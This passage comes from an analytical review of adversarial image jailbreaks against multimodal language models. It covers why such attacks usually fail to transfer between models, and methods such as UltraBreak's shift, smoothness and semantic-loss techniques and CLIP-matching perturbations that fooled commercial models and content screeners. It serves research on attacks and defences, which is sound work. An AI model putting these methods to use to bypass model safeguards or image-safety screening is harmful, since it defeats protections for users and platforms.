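images: 256^(512 × 512 × 3) ≈ 10^1,900,000

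suffixes: 160,000^20 ≈ 10^104

There are so many possible images that a search can quickly find one that exploits peculiarities of the attacked model. Adding seven models rules out many of these images but leaves enough for the search to exploit the peculiarities of all eight without finding a weakness they share. If attacking eight models at once had left few suitable images, the search should have slowed down or ended with a higher loss, but it did neither.

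Schaeffer and colleagues pointed to a parallel in research on classifiers. *Multi-attacks* (2023) reports that adding the same perturbation to more than 100 photographs can make a classifier give each one a label chosen in advance. A single perturbation can evidently meet many unrelated goals at once.

A simplified calculation shows how the same idea could account for the success with near-copies. Suppose that each model has one direction in pixel space along which a perturbation makes it comply, and that the directions of any two models have a cosine of c. The attacker finds the smallest perturbation with full effect on k models. Its effect on a model outside the group, as a share of the full effect, is then

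k · c / (1 + (k − 1) · c)

| Similarity of the models | 1 attacked model | 2 attacked models | 8 attacked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unrelated (c = 0.01) | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Closely related (c = 0.5) | 50% | 67% | 89% |

Real models are not linear, and these cosines don't come from measurements. Still, much as in the experiments, adding models helps a great deal if they resemble the target and hardly at all otherwise.

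However, the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation. Images for classifiers also have a vast number of possible values, yet attacks on classifiers often transfer. Classifiers must therefore share more weaknesses than multimodal models do, and the conjecture doesn't explain why. It also doesn't explain why a single change to the connector's training stopped transfer.

The conjecture predicts that restricting the image should improve transfer. Older results from Qi and colleagues mildly support this. Of their four images, the one with the tightest budget, 16/255, transferred best for four of the six pairs of models. Images without a budget had no effect on LLaVA unless they were made on LLaVA itself. But the image without a budget transferred best from LLaVA to InstructBLIP, so a tighter budget doesn't always improve transfer.

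### Models that turn pictures into tokens

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon, an open Meta model that, like Emu3, converts pictures into discrete tokens. Its image tokeniser computes 1,024 vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list. This replacement blocks the gradient, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the chosen entry the same.

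To get around this, the researchers trained a small network, called the tokeniser shortcut, to approximate the replacement with a smooth function. One version outputs vectors for the language model directly. The other outputs a probability for every possible token, and the model receives the average of the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities. Ordinary gradient descent on the pixels works again with either version.

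An image made with the first version and optimised on 10 requests succeeded on 72.5% of 80 new requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The 72.5% was almost certainly measured with the shortcut still attached to Chameleon. In a separate test with one image per request, images from the first version succeeded 70.0% of the time with the shortcut and never without it. Images from the second version succeeded 71.3% of the time with the shortcut and 47.5% without it, so an attacker could use only the second kind on an unaltered copy of the model.

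Rando and colleagues then tried attacks made on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on two other models. All the attacks in this table were optimised on 10 requests:

| Attack | Chameleon 30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image, shortcut to vectors | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Image, shortcut to token probabilities | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG text | 6.3% | 41.3% |

The test used 80 requests, so the rise from 8.8% to 10.0% is one extra harmful answer. Images made for a single request did no better, even the kind that had worked 47.5% of the time on the unaltered smaller Chameleon. The larger Chameleon is a hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack, and the researchers found that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. LLaVA-1.6 is more informative because the GCG text did transfer to it, though unreliably. Text optimised on 20 requests scored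 7.5%, below the baseline.

Discrete image tokens therefore don't make attack images transfer. This fits the degrees-of-freedom conjecture, because 1,024 image tokens still leave far more freedom than the 20 text tokens GCG used. It also fits the simpler possibility that text attacks carry over better because different models process text more similarly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* later reported that GCG suffixes can transfer even among Prismatic models, the collection on which attack images had failed to transfer.

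### The dispute over the earlier success

These results left the success of Niu and colleagues to be explained. Their highest rates combine two images, made with different random seeds, and apparently count a request if either image worked. They also include the rephrasings and partial answers that Niu and colleagues accepted as successes. Separating these out gives more modest results:

| Target | Two images, any kind of success | Two images, direct harmful answers only | Average for one image, any kind of success |
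|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59% | 59% | 42% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| InstructBLIP | 33% | 6% | 19% |
| LLaVA | 28% | 28% | 21% |

In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the conflict but weren't sure which was right. Their best argument is that Niu and colleagues didn't report how often the four models complied without the attack, and that the attack's success rate of about 25% on LLaVA is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own models with ordinary pictures. They also sent LLaVA the request from one of the published examples of successful transfer, which asked for a fake news story about a politician, but left out the image. LLaVA wrote a very similar story.

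They added that many of the differences between conditions were only about 5 points, while their own scores could vary by 10 points because models sample their answers at random. The size of the test supports this concern, since with 100 requests and a true rate of 25%, chance alone would often move the result by 4 points or more.

Two other objections are harder to assess because the papers disagree about what Niu and colleagues did. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense. But Niu and colleagues wrote that they counted irrelevant answers as failures. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the attack images started as pictures of harmful objects, such as a grenade, so an answer about the picture could look like a jailbreak. The original paper, however, says this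 type of attack started from a plain grey image.

The reply gives good reason to doubt the results on LLaVA and InstructBLIP. It doesn't refute the 59% on mPLUG-Owl2, where every counted answer was direct, because nobody in the dispute published that model's baseline on the same requests. Some transfer to MiniGPT-v2 would also be unsurprising, because it and one of the three surrogates both use LLaMA-2 and may be similar in other ways.

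### How much the failure proves

Schaeffer and colleagues tried hard to find transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed, but they were careful not to claim that none exist. They lacked the computing power to test more sophisticated attacks, and wrote that optimising the images differently might have changed their findings significantly. GCG's success where older text searches had failed is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

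Unlike the older text searches, which often failed even on the model they were attacking, these image searches always succeeded on it. The optimiser was strong enough, but the inclusion of several models at once was the only part of its objective that favoured images that work on unfamiliar models. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ordinary gradient descent, even on eight varied models, doesn't produce transferable images, but much weaker evidence about attacks designed for transfer. Cui and colleagues later achieved transfer by constraining the image during the search.

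## 2025: an explanation from where the perturbation enters the model

Schaeffer and colleagues had left two findings unexplained. Perturbed images often transfer between image classifiers but hardly ever between multimodal models, and one extra stage of connector training was enough to stop transfer between two models that had started out identical. In October 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, proposed that both findings depend on where the perturbation enters the model.

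They distinguish data-space attacks from representation-space attacks. A data-space attack changes something that every model receives in the same form, such as the characters of a message. A representation-space attack changes the vectors inside one particular model. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer between models, while representation-space attacks fail on other models unless the models' vectors happen to be geometrically aligned. They group image jailbreaks with representation-space attacks, even though the attacker changes only pixels.

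### The same function in different coordinates

Their mathematical argument uses a pair of toy networks. The network under attack turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

F(x) = w · φ(x)

Think of the score F(x) as the model's inclination to comply. Now take any invertible matrix Q and build a twin whose internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and whose weights are Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out:

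F′(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = F(x)

The twins F and F′ give the same score for every input. A perturbed input x + δ is also an input, so F′(x + δ) = F(x + δ) for any δ, and a data-space attack on one twin has exactly the same effect on the other.

Suppose instead that the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector d to the internal numbers. In the original network, the score changes by w · d. In the twin, the same d changes it by

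(Qᵀw) · d = w · Qd

These two changes generally differ. For example, let H = 2, w = (1, 0) and d = (1, 0), so the attack raises the original score by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qd is (0, 1) and the twin's score doesn't change. If Q is a half turn, the twin's score falls by 1 and the attack makes the twin safer. An attacker who knew Q could add Q⁻¹d instead and raise the twin's score by 1.

To estimate how much of an attack survives by luck, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation (allowing reflections). The most effective d of a given length points along w. Its effect on the twin, as a share of its effect on the original, is the transfer ratio:

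R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. A random rotation sends w in a completely random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, and R has a standard deviation of 1/√H. Its average size is about

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models the researchers tested, H is 4,096. The average size of R is then about 1.2%, and its standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6%. A ratio of 10% would be more than six standard deviations from zero. The researchers bound the chance of a ratio at least that large in either direction by 2 · exp(−(H − 1) · 0.1²/2), which is less than 3 in a billion.

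Even 1.2% overstates the attack's effect, because it ignores the sign. The perturbation pushes the twin towards refusal half the time, so the average effect is zero.

### What transferred in the experiments

Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on ten image classifiers. A universal perturbation of the pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one it was made for, or slightly less often. At every hidden layer tested, a perturbation of the hidden vectors fooled only the classifier it was made for, even though the others had the same architecture.

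Gupta and colleagues attacked language models in representation space with a soft prompt, a sequence of freely chosen vectors placed in front of the request's token embeddings. They optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and tried each one on other models whose vectors had the same length. The search was unstable and often failed even on the model under attack. When it succeeded, the soft prompt almost never worked on another model. The researchers acknowledge that the instability limits this evidence.

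People who use soft prompts for harmless tasks had already run into the same problem. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports that soft prompts transfer "extremely poorly" between models, except between a small model and the larger one it learned to imitate. Those two are probably an exception because the small model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) confirms that vectors of equal length aren't enough for a prompt to transfer. Training a network to translate the vectors for the new model helped, but the translated prompts still performed worse than handwritten ones.

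Closely related models give a less clear result. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts that help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs. The same prompts, loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, raised its average score from 9.9 to 10.7, compared with 14.7 on the original model. They helped on 13 of 20 datasets and hurt on 7. Twenty coin tosses give 13 or more heads about 13% of the time, so this split alone is weak evidence that the two models' vectors correspond.

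Gupta and colleagues tested whether multimodal models resist every kind of transferred attack by attacking 16 Prismatic models through text. They used GCG to optimise each suffix on two of the models, then tried it on the other 14 without an image. Every suffix transferred to some of the new models, with success rates on individual models ranging from 0% to 100%.

The 16 models combine three types of encoder with a smaller number of language models, so some targets shared a language model with a model that was attacked directly, which probably helped the suffixes. But images had failed under the same favourable conditions, even when optimised on eight models. The contrast between text and images on these models is therefore real, although the suffixes were far from reliable.

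### When the vectors line up

Under the theory, models whose vectors line up are an exception, and Gupta and colleagues tested this by making such models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on three datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps up to step 800, which gave them 13 versions including the starting model. Soft prompts optimised on one version consistently worked on the others, and many succeeded as often there as on the version they were optimised on.

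The researchers then ran 100 ordinary texts through the models and compared the internal vectors using average cosine and centred kernel alignment (CKA). The average cosine measures whether two models' vectors for the same text point in the same direction. CKA measures whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Rotating all of one model's vectors together changes the cosine but not the CKA.

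| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same Llama model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 |
| Developed independently | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 |

The transfer ratio gives a rough sense of what the cosines mean. If fine-tuning rotates the direction that matters for compliance as little as it rotates the vectors in general, a soft prompt should keep most of its effect after fine-tuning. It should lose almost all of its effect when transferred between independent models.

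For multimodal models, the researchers compared the vectors of 100 small photographs at the encoder's output, the connector's output and the language model's last layer. At the connector's output, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer, models built on the same language model had very similar vectors again. The researchers therefore bypassed the connector and optimised a perturbation of the vectors after it, against the language model alone. This perturbation did transfer to other models.

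That result is the most direct evidence for their account, because it places the obstacle between the pixels and the language model. It is also consistent with the puzzling finding about the extra stage of connector training. It doesn't give outsiders a new attack, however, because they can upload images to a product but can't insert vectors into it.

### Are real models rotated copies of each other?

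In practice, separately trained networks don't compute exactly the same function, and they differ by more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues list this as a limitation. The independent models with a low cosine and a high CKA look like rotated copies, but the CKA formula in the paper's appendix omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector. Without that step, a large component shared by all the text vectors can push the score towards 1 even for dissimilar models.

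A later study of harmless behaviour supports the rotation picture better. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed for each word the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to output it. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. In the middle layers, the transferred directions affected the second model's word probabilities similarly to its own directions, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation vanished when they fitted the rotation to wrongly paired words. The rotation did 92% as well as the best linear map.

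Rotations also transferred directions into a vision-language model. The researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model, rotated it and added it to Qwen3-VL-2B's vectors for one half of a picture showing two dogs. The model's output then described an elephant in that half. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, this worked 92% of the time, and never with the wrongly fitted rotation. Earlier, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reported similar transfers between language models of the same family, using a fitted linear map.

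So independent models differ partly by a rotation, and that rotation can be found. But Murphy and Brostow needed the weights of both models to fit it, and an outsider attacking a commercial product wouldn't have both. They also transferred only the directions of single words, and a jailbreak may not transfer as well.

Gupta and colleagues worried that models' representations may grow more alike as models get larger, which would make representation-space attacks transferable. But the twins' representations have exactly the same arrangement, up to a rotation, and an attack on one twin's vectors still barely transfers to the other, so a shared arrangement isn't enough. Convergence would matter more for pixel attacks, since models that respond alike to every picture would also respond alike to a perturbed one.

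The evidence on whether this convergence will continue is mixed. Murphy and Brostow found that agreement among language models rose up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that pictures and text contain different information, so no linear map can fully align their representations at any scale. Even if that is right, two models could still come to represent pictures alike.

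### Is an image really a representation-space attack?

Pixels, like characters, are input that both twins share. If x in the derivation above is a picture, a perturbed version of it works equally well on both twins, however Q transforms their vectors. The derivation therefore doesn't predict that image jailbreaks fail to transfer. Transfer fails because real multimodal models aren't twins and respond differently to the same perturbed picture.

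The classifier experiment strengthens this objection. The classifiers' hidden vectors weren't aligned either, which is the researchers' explanation for why attacks on those vectors failed, yet pixel attacks transferred. The later layers of each classifier had learned to process that classifier's own vectors, much as a language model learns to process the output of its own connector. Text also passes through model-specific vectors, because every model has its own embedding table. Unaligned vectors inside the models therefore can't be enough to stop an attack on the input from transferring.

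The connector must therefore be special, and Gupta and colleagues suggest how. They borrow terms from earlier research to contrast "Anna Karenina" training, in which all successful models end up much the same inside, with "snowflake" training, in which each ends up different. They suspect that language models belong to the first group and the image side of multimodal models to the second. On this view, training makes each connector handle ordinary photographs well, but nothing makes two connectors respond alike to the strange pictures an optimiser produces.

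This is plausible, but the similarity measurements don't test it, because they were made on ordinary photographs. A better test would track how one perturbation moves the vectors in two models and check whether both language models respond to the movement in the same way.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, partly addresses this. It states that image perturbations produce perpendicular vectors in different models, and that aligning the representations restores the transfer of image jailbreaks. The restored transfer is the stronger evidence, since perpendicular vectors may be just as common among classifiers. The later version also describes the mismatch as a natural defence. Any such defence is accidental, and a company that reuses a published model with its connector shouldn't rely on it.

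Adversarial images made for purposes other than jailbreaking can also transfer between models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes images that make versions of LLaVA give wrong captions and answers. The images transferred well between models with related encoders but poorly between encoder families, even when the language model was the same. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), researchers perturbed the figures in scientific papers so that a multimodal model peer-reviewing them would give a higher score. Figures perturbed using one model also raised the scores that other models gave.

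These goals are easier to reach than a universal jailbreak, which has to make the model follow many different requests that it would normally refuse. Almost any damage to the encoder's output can spoil a caption, and a review score can move in only two directions. Gupta and colleagues noticed that earlier successes with images had also involved easier goals, such as general toxicity or a single target, or had used meaningful pictures instead of noise. They could not tell which of these differences mattered most. The evidence therefore supports their account better as an explanation of why universal jailbreak noise fails than as a rule about all perturbed images.

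Chameleon is a difficult case for the theory. Gupta and colleagues tested only models with a separate connector, and they supposed that Chameleon's image vectors also differ between models. But the smaller and larger Chameleon use the same image tokeniser, so both receive a picture as the same sequence of tokens, much like text. If the theory is right, at least some attacks should transfer between them, but Rando and colleagues found no transfer. This is a weak counterexample, though, because the larger model was hard to attack by any means.

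### Text transfer also depends on representations

The theory implies that data-space attacks can transfer, but not that they always do. The same was true of classifiers. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that different classifiers have decision boundaries close to each other and share much of the space of successful perturbations, but they also constructed cases in which attacks on the input did not transfer. An attack can transfer only if the models share a weakness as well as an input.

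Language models that represent prompts similarly seem more likely to be vulnerable to the same text jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open language models. They measured how similar two models were by comparing which harmless prompts each model represented close together. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer of jailbreaks, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

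They then made models more similar by training one on another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks made on the trained model transferred better to the model it had imitated, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer and not just correlated with it. An attacker can train such a model without the target's weights or any harmful answers from it.

The type of text matters too. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the same study, reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher. Both are data-space attacks, so where they enter the model can't explain the difference.

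Similarity between models also can't fully explain transfer, because transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that GCG suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak. In general, a suffix was more likely to transfer if it strongly shifted the model's internal state away from the direction associated with refusal. A suffix made to overcome a strong tendency to refuse may be more than strong enough to work on a model with a weaker one.

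Cui and colleagues offer a different explanation for why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. They argue that the usual loss function creates a spiky loss landscape, in which the search finds images that fit only the surrogate. If unaligned connectors are the main obstacle, changing only the search should help an attacker little. But if overfitting is the main obstacle, a smoother objective and tighter limits on the image should make jailbreaks transfer even between models whose connectors remain as different as before.

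## 2025 to 2026: perturbations built to work on unseen and commercial models

In March 2025, images perturbed with a new method, using only open models, fooled GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 more than 90% of the time. The year before, Schaeffer and colleagues had found almost no transfer among more than 40 open models. The two results are compatible because the 2025 images made models describe something that wasn't in the picture, while Schaeffer and colleagues had tried to make models comply with harmful requests.

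Researchers use the term "adversarial attack" both for attacks on integrity, which make a model's output wrong, and for attacks on safety, which include jailbreaks. They also report an attack success rate for both, so the two are easy to confuse. Jain and colleagues surveyed 65 studies and classed 20 as attacks on integrity and 21 as attacks on safety.

### Making a model see a different picture

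Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, started with an ordinary photograph and a target picture of something else. They altered the photograph, within a budget of 16/255, until three public CLIP encoders gave it almost the same vector as the target. The search maximises

average over encoders f of cos(f(crop(x + δ)), f(crop(t)))

where x is the photograph, δ the perturbation and t the target picture. Each step uses a fresh random crop of the photograph, enlarged to full size. Without the cropping, the altered photograph matched the target more closely on the three CLIP encoders but fooled the commercial models least often. A better score on the surrogates meant a worse attack, which is what overfitting looks like.

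The researchers tested 100 photographs. They counted a success if a language model rated the descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture as more than 0.3 similar, on a scale up to 1. They also labelled each target with a few keywords and checked how many appeared in the description:

| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | Every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
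| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |

The weakest older attacks scored between 0% and 2% on the similarity measure, so chance matches must be rare and cannot explain the 95%. But the threshold is lenient, and the models usually recognized only part of the target picture.

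Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, raised the threshold to 0.5 and tested newer models. Li and colleagues' method averaged 36.2% over ten commercial models, including 29.1% on GPT-5.4. The drop from 95% reflects both the stricter threshold and the newer models, and the figures don't separate their effects. Nie and colleagues' own attack averaged 77.1%, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. It matches the target at several late layers of the CLIP encoders instead of only the last one, randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search, and penalises perturbations that work much better on one encoder than on another. Captions guide the search, but the attacker alters only the image, so the attack is unimodal.

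Claude's apparent resistance in 2025 did not last, and even the older method fooled Claude 4.6 more often than it fooled GPT-5.4. Reasoning did not protect models either. When Nie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason at high effort before answering, the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. Li and colleagues had also seen little benefit with o1, and suggested that such models reason only in text, about an image they have already misread.

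However, there is some evidence that newer models can be harder to fool with a given attack, at least until someone builds a better one. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes an attack that alters both a picture and its caption before the model is asked whether the two match. It succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 72% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but 35% and 50% on their respective GPT-5 successors.

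This kind of attack transfers when jailbreaks don't, probably because every developer trains its model to recognise the same things. A photograph that several encoders recognise as a street market produces vectors much like those of a real street market, and any connector can handle those. The language model then describes what the vectors represent, as it normally would, and the attack has no refusal to overcome.

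### Wrong, but not on command

Making a model misdescribe an image is also much easier than making it output a chosen sentence. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) sent perturbed photographs with harmless questions to four small open models to try to make them output a particular phrase, such as a web address. The perturbation changed the answer in 66.4% of 6,615 cases. Content related to the phrase appeared in 50 cases (0.756%), and the phrase itself appeared in two.

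The 66.4% average combines BLIP-2, whose answer never changed in 2,205 cases, with other models whose answers changed at least 99% of the time. The low rate for the phrase is partly due to the method, which makes an image that encodes the phrase and then converts that image into faint noise to add to other photographs. Liu and Lao found that this conversion erases some of the detail. Bailey and colleagues, who optimised directly on the model they attacked, had forced exact sentences far more reliably.

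Misdescription can still be a safety problem, because companies use multimodal models to screen uploaded pictures. Nie and colleagues tried their attack on pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes. The share that GPT-5.5 recognised as unsafe fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) similarly used perturbed images to inflate the scores given by models that grade pictures for quality or safety.

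In these cases the model applies its rules to a picture it has misidentified. A jailbreak has to make the model break those rules even when the harmful request is written plainly beside the image. A disguised picture of a weapon doesn't do that by itself, so Shayegani and colleagues also had to replace the request with a vague question.

### How UltraBreak restricts the search

In February 2026, Cui and colleagues published UltraBreak, the most direct attempt to overcome the transfer failures of 2024. They optimised one image on one surrogate model, Qwen2-VL 7B, using five harmful requests from each of ten topics, then tested it on other requests and models. They made three changes to stop the image from overfitting to the surrogate.

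The program shifts, rotates and resizes the image at random before every step. A pattern that works only when certain pixels line up with the encoder's patches will fail after a small shift, so the search can't rely on it. Another model may rescale the image first or cut it into different patches, which disturbs the alignment similarly.

A smoothness penalty, called total variation, charges the search for differences between neighbouring pixels:

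TV(x) = Σᵢⱼ √((xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²)

The penalty favours large, plain shapes over fine noise. For a 224 by 224 picture made of black (0) and white (1) pixels, it is 223 if one half is black and the other white, because only the pixels along the line where the halves meet add to the penalty. If the pixels alternate like a chessboard, every pixel adds to it and the total is about 70,300.

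The last change is to the target. Niu and colleagues, like most others, had rewarded the exact words of an affirmative answer. UltraBreak rewards words with similar vectors. At each position t, it averages the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities pₜ that the model gives them:

μₜ = Σᵥ pₜ(v) · emb(v)

It then compares this average with the vectors of the target answer y, which has n tokens:

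L = (1/n) · Σₜ [1 − cos(μₜ, Σⱼ≥ₜ wₜⱼ · emb(yⱼ))]

The weights w are spread over the current and later target words, with more weight on those closest to what the model is already likely to write.

Suppose the target begins with "Sure", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1%. The exact-word loss for that position is −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9, whether the model was about to produce another word of agreement or a refusal. Suppose also that the vector for the agreeing word has a cosine of 0.8 with the vector for "Sure", and the vector for the refusing word has a cosine of 0.1. With all the weight on the current word, the new loss is about 0.2 for the agreeing word and 0.9 for the refusing word, so it can guide the search toward agreement. An image that can succeed with any form of agreement also has less need to rely on whatever makes the surrogate produce one particular word.

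The result depends on how widely the weighting is spread. When Cui and colleagues confined it to the current word, the surrogate produced "Sure" with near certainty. The most likely first token became a comma when they spread it too widely, because a comma appears later in the target answer, and this did not help the attack.

### Results beside the baseline

An automatic judge, trained to recognise harmful answers, scored the replies. The open models in this table exclude the surrogate. SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench are collections of harmful requests for testing multimodal models, and UMK is a joint attack that optimises an image and a suffix together:

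| Requests and targets | No attack | Qi and colleagues' image | UMK | FigStep | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6% | 41.5% | 20.0% | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | not tested | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1% | 28.2% | 21.8% | not tested | 58.5% |
| Mixed set, three small commercial models | 20.0% | 11.5% | 14.6% | not tested | 32.3% |

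UltraBreak raised the average on every set, with the largest increase on AdvBench, where models rarely complied without an attack. The harmful answers were also more specific and convincing, qualities that StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 1. On AdvBench, the average StrongREJECT score over four unseen models rose from 0.06 to 0.45.

Most of the older results are no better than using no attack, and many are worse. UMK clearly failed to transfer. It succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests on the surrogate but on only 0.6% with Qwen-VL-Chat, an earlier model from the same developer. The image made with Qi and colleagues' method failed even on the surrogate, where it cut compliance from 18.4% to 1.0%, so its poor results on other models are little evidence about transfer. The corpus of insults that worked as an optimization target on MiniGPT-4 in 2023 may be a bad target for a newer model.

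FigStep, the unoptimised typographic attack, came within 5 points of UltraBreak on SafeBench and beat it on two of the five models, including GLM-4.1V, where it scored 88.3% against UltraBreak's 66.0%. UltraBreak uses the same image for every request, whereas FigStep needs a new one each time, but reusing an image is little advantage to an attacker with only one request.

### How much the image contributes

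UltraBreak also rewords the request and tells the model how to begin its answer. The optimiser doesn't change these words, so the attack counts as unimodal, but comparing it with plain requests doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the image. This problem is common, and *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) criticises HADES for likewise changing the text along with the image.

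Cui and colleagues did run the missing test. They sent the reworded requests without an image to the surrogate and four of the unseen models. The first four rows below are for SafeBench:

| Target | Plain request | Reworded, no image | Reworded, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |
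| Average, SafeBench | 40.9% | 40.8% | 71.8% |
| Average, AdvBench | 6.3% | 25.5% | 57.6% |

The image adds about 31 points on SafeBench and 32 on AdvBench. This large effect is the best evidence so far that one optimised image can weaken refusals in models that were not used to create it.

The text alone was enough to bypass LLaVA-1.6's safety training, so results on that model barely measure the image's effect. LLaVA-1.6 also accounts for nearly all of the gain from rewording on AdvBench. Without it, the image raises the average from 23.7% to 66.4% on SafeBench and from 4.3% to 45.9% on AdvBench.

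For GLM-4.1V, the image's measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. The plain request succeeded 46.0% of the time, and rewording it lowered that rate sharply. Adding the image raised the reworded request's success rate by 58 points, but the whole attack gained only 20 points over the plain request.

Comparing against an ordinary picture as well as no picture would have been better, though the difference between the two was tiny in MMJailBench. More seriously, Cui and colleagues evaluated only one image for each version of the attack. GCG's results vary a great deal from run to run, and the paper doesn't show whether UltraBreak's do.

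They concluded that the attack doesn't depend on the wording, because three different opening phrases gave similar results on GLM-4.1V, between 66.0% and 72.1%. But all three used the same kind of instruction, so supporting the conclusion would have required sending the image with plain requests.

### Which changes matter

Cui and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Surrogate, SafeBench | Four unseen models, SafeBench | Four unseen models, AdvBench |
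|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded text only | 15.9% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| No restrictions on the image | 89.8% | 52.0% | 29.9% |
| Exact-word loss | 72.4% | 55.8% | 40.2% |
| No adaptive weights | 68.3% | 57.5% | unclear |
| Full method | 81.6% | 71.8% | 57.6% |

The unrestricted image did best on the surrogate and added little elsewhere, as the overfitting diagnosis predicts. The restrictions alone weren't enough either. With the exact-word loss, the restricted image scored lower on both the surrogate and the unseen models, probably because very few images can produce exact words under random shifts. I marked one entry unclear because two of the four AdvBench figures behind it match the SafeBench figures to the second decimal, and neither is a possible percentage of AdvBench's 520 requests.

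The smoothness penalty helps the attack less than the other restrictions do. Averaged across Qwen-VL-Chat and GLM-4.1V, the attack's success rate was 69.4% with the penalty, 65.9% without it, and 63.2% when Cui and colleagues doubled its strength. The penalty was unnecessary on GLM-4.1V. Removing every restriction cut the average to 48.4%, so the random shifts and rotations probably account for most of the improvement.

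Cui and colleagues support their new loss partly with plots of both losses along two random directions in image space, where the exact-word loss looked jagged and theirs looked smooth. The drop of about 16 points in the table is better evidence, because the plots cover only two directions out of 150,528, and a loss that can only range from 0 to 2 will tend to look smoother than one with no upper limit.

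### Shapes that look like letters

Without restrictions, the optimised image looks like noise. Adding the random shifts and rotations produces shapes that resemble written characters, and the smoothness penalty makes them clearer. The method wasn't designed to produce letters, but Cui and colleagues suggest that they appear because developers train most multimodal models to read text in pictures, so letter-like shapes have a similar effect on many models.

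This fits the conjecture of Schaeffer and colleagues that images fail to transfer because the attacker has too much freedom. UltraBreak restricts that freedom, and its images transfer better even though it uses only one surrogate model, compared with the eight that Schaeffer and colleagues used. But Cui and colleagues did not test the models on which the earlier images had failed, so the difference could be partly due to the choice of target models.

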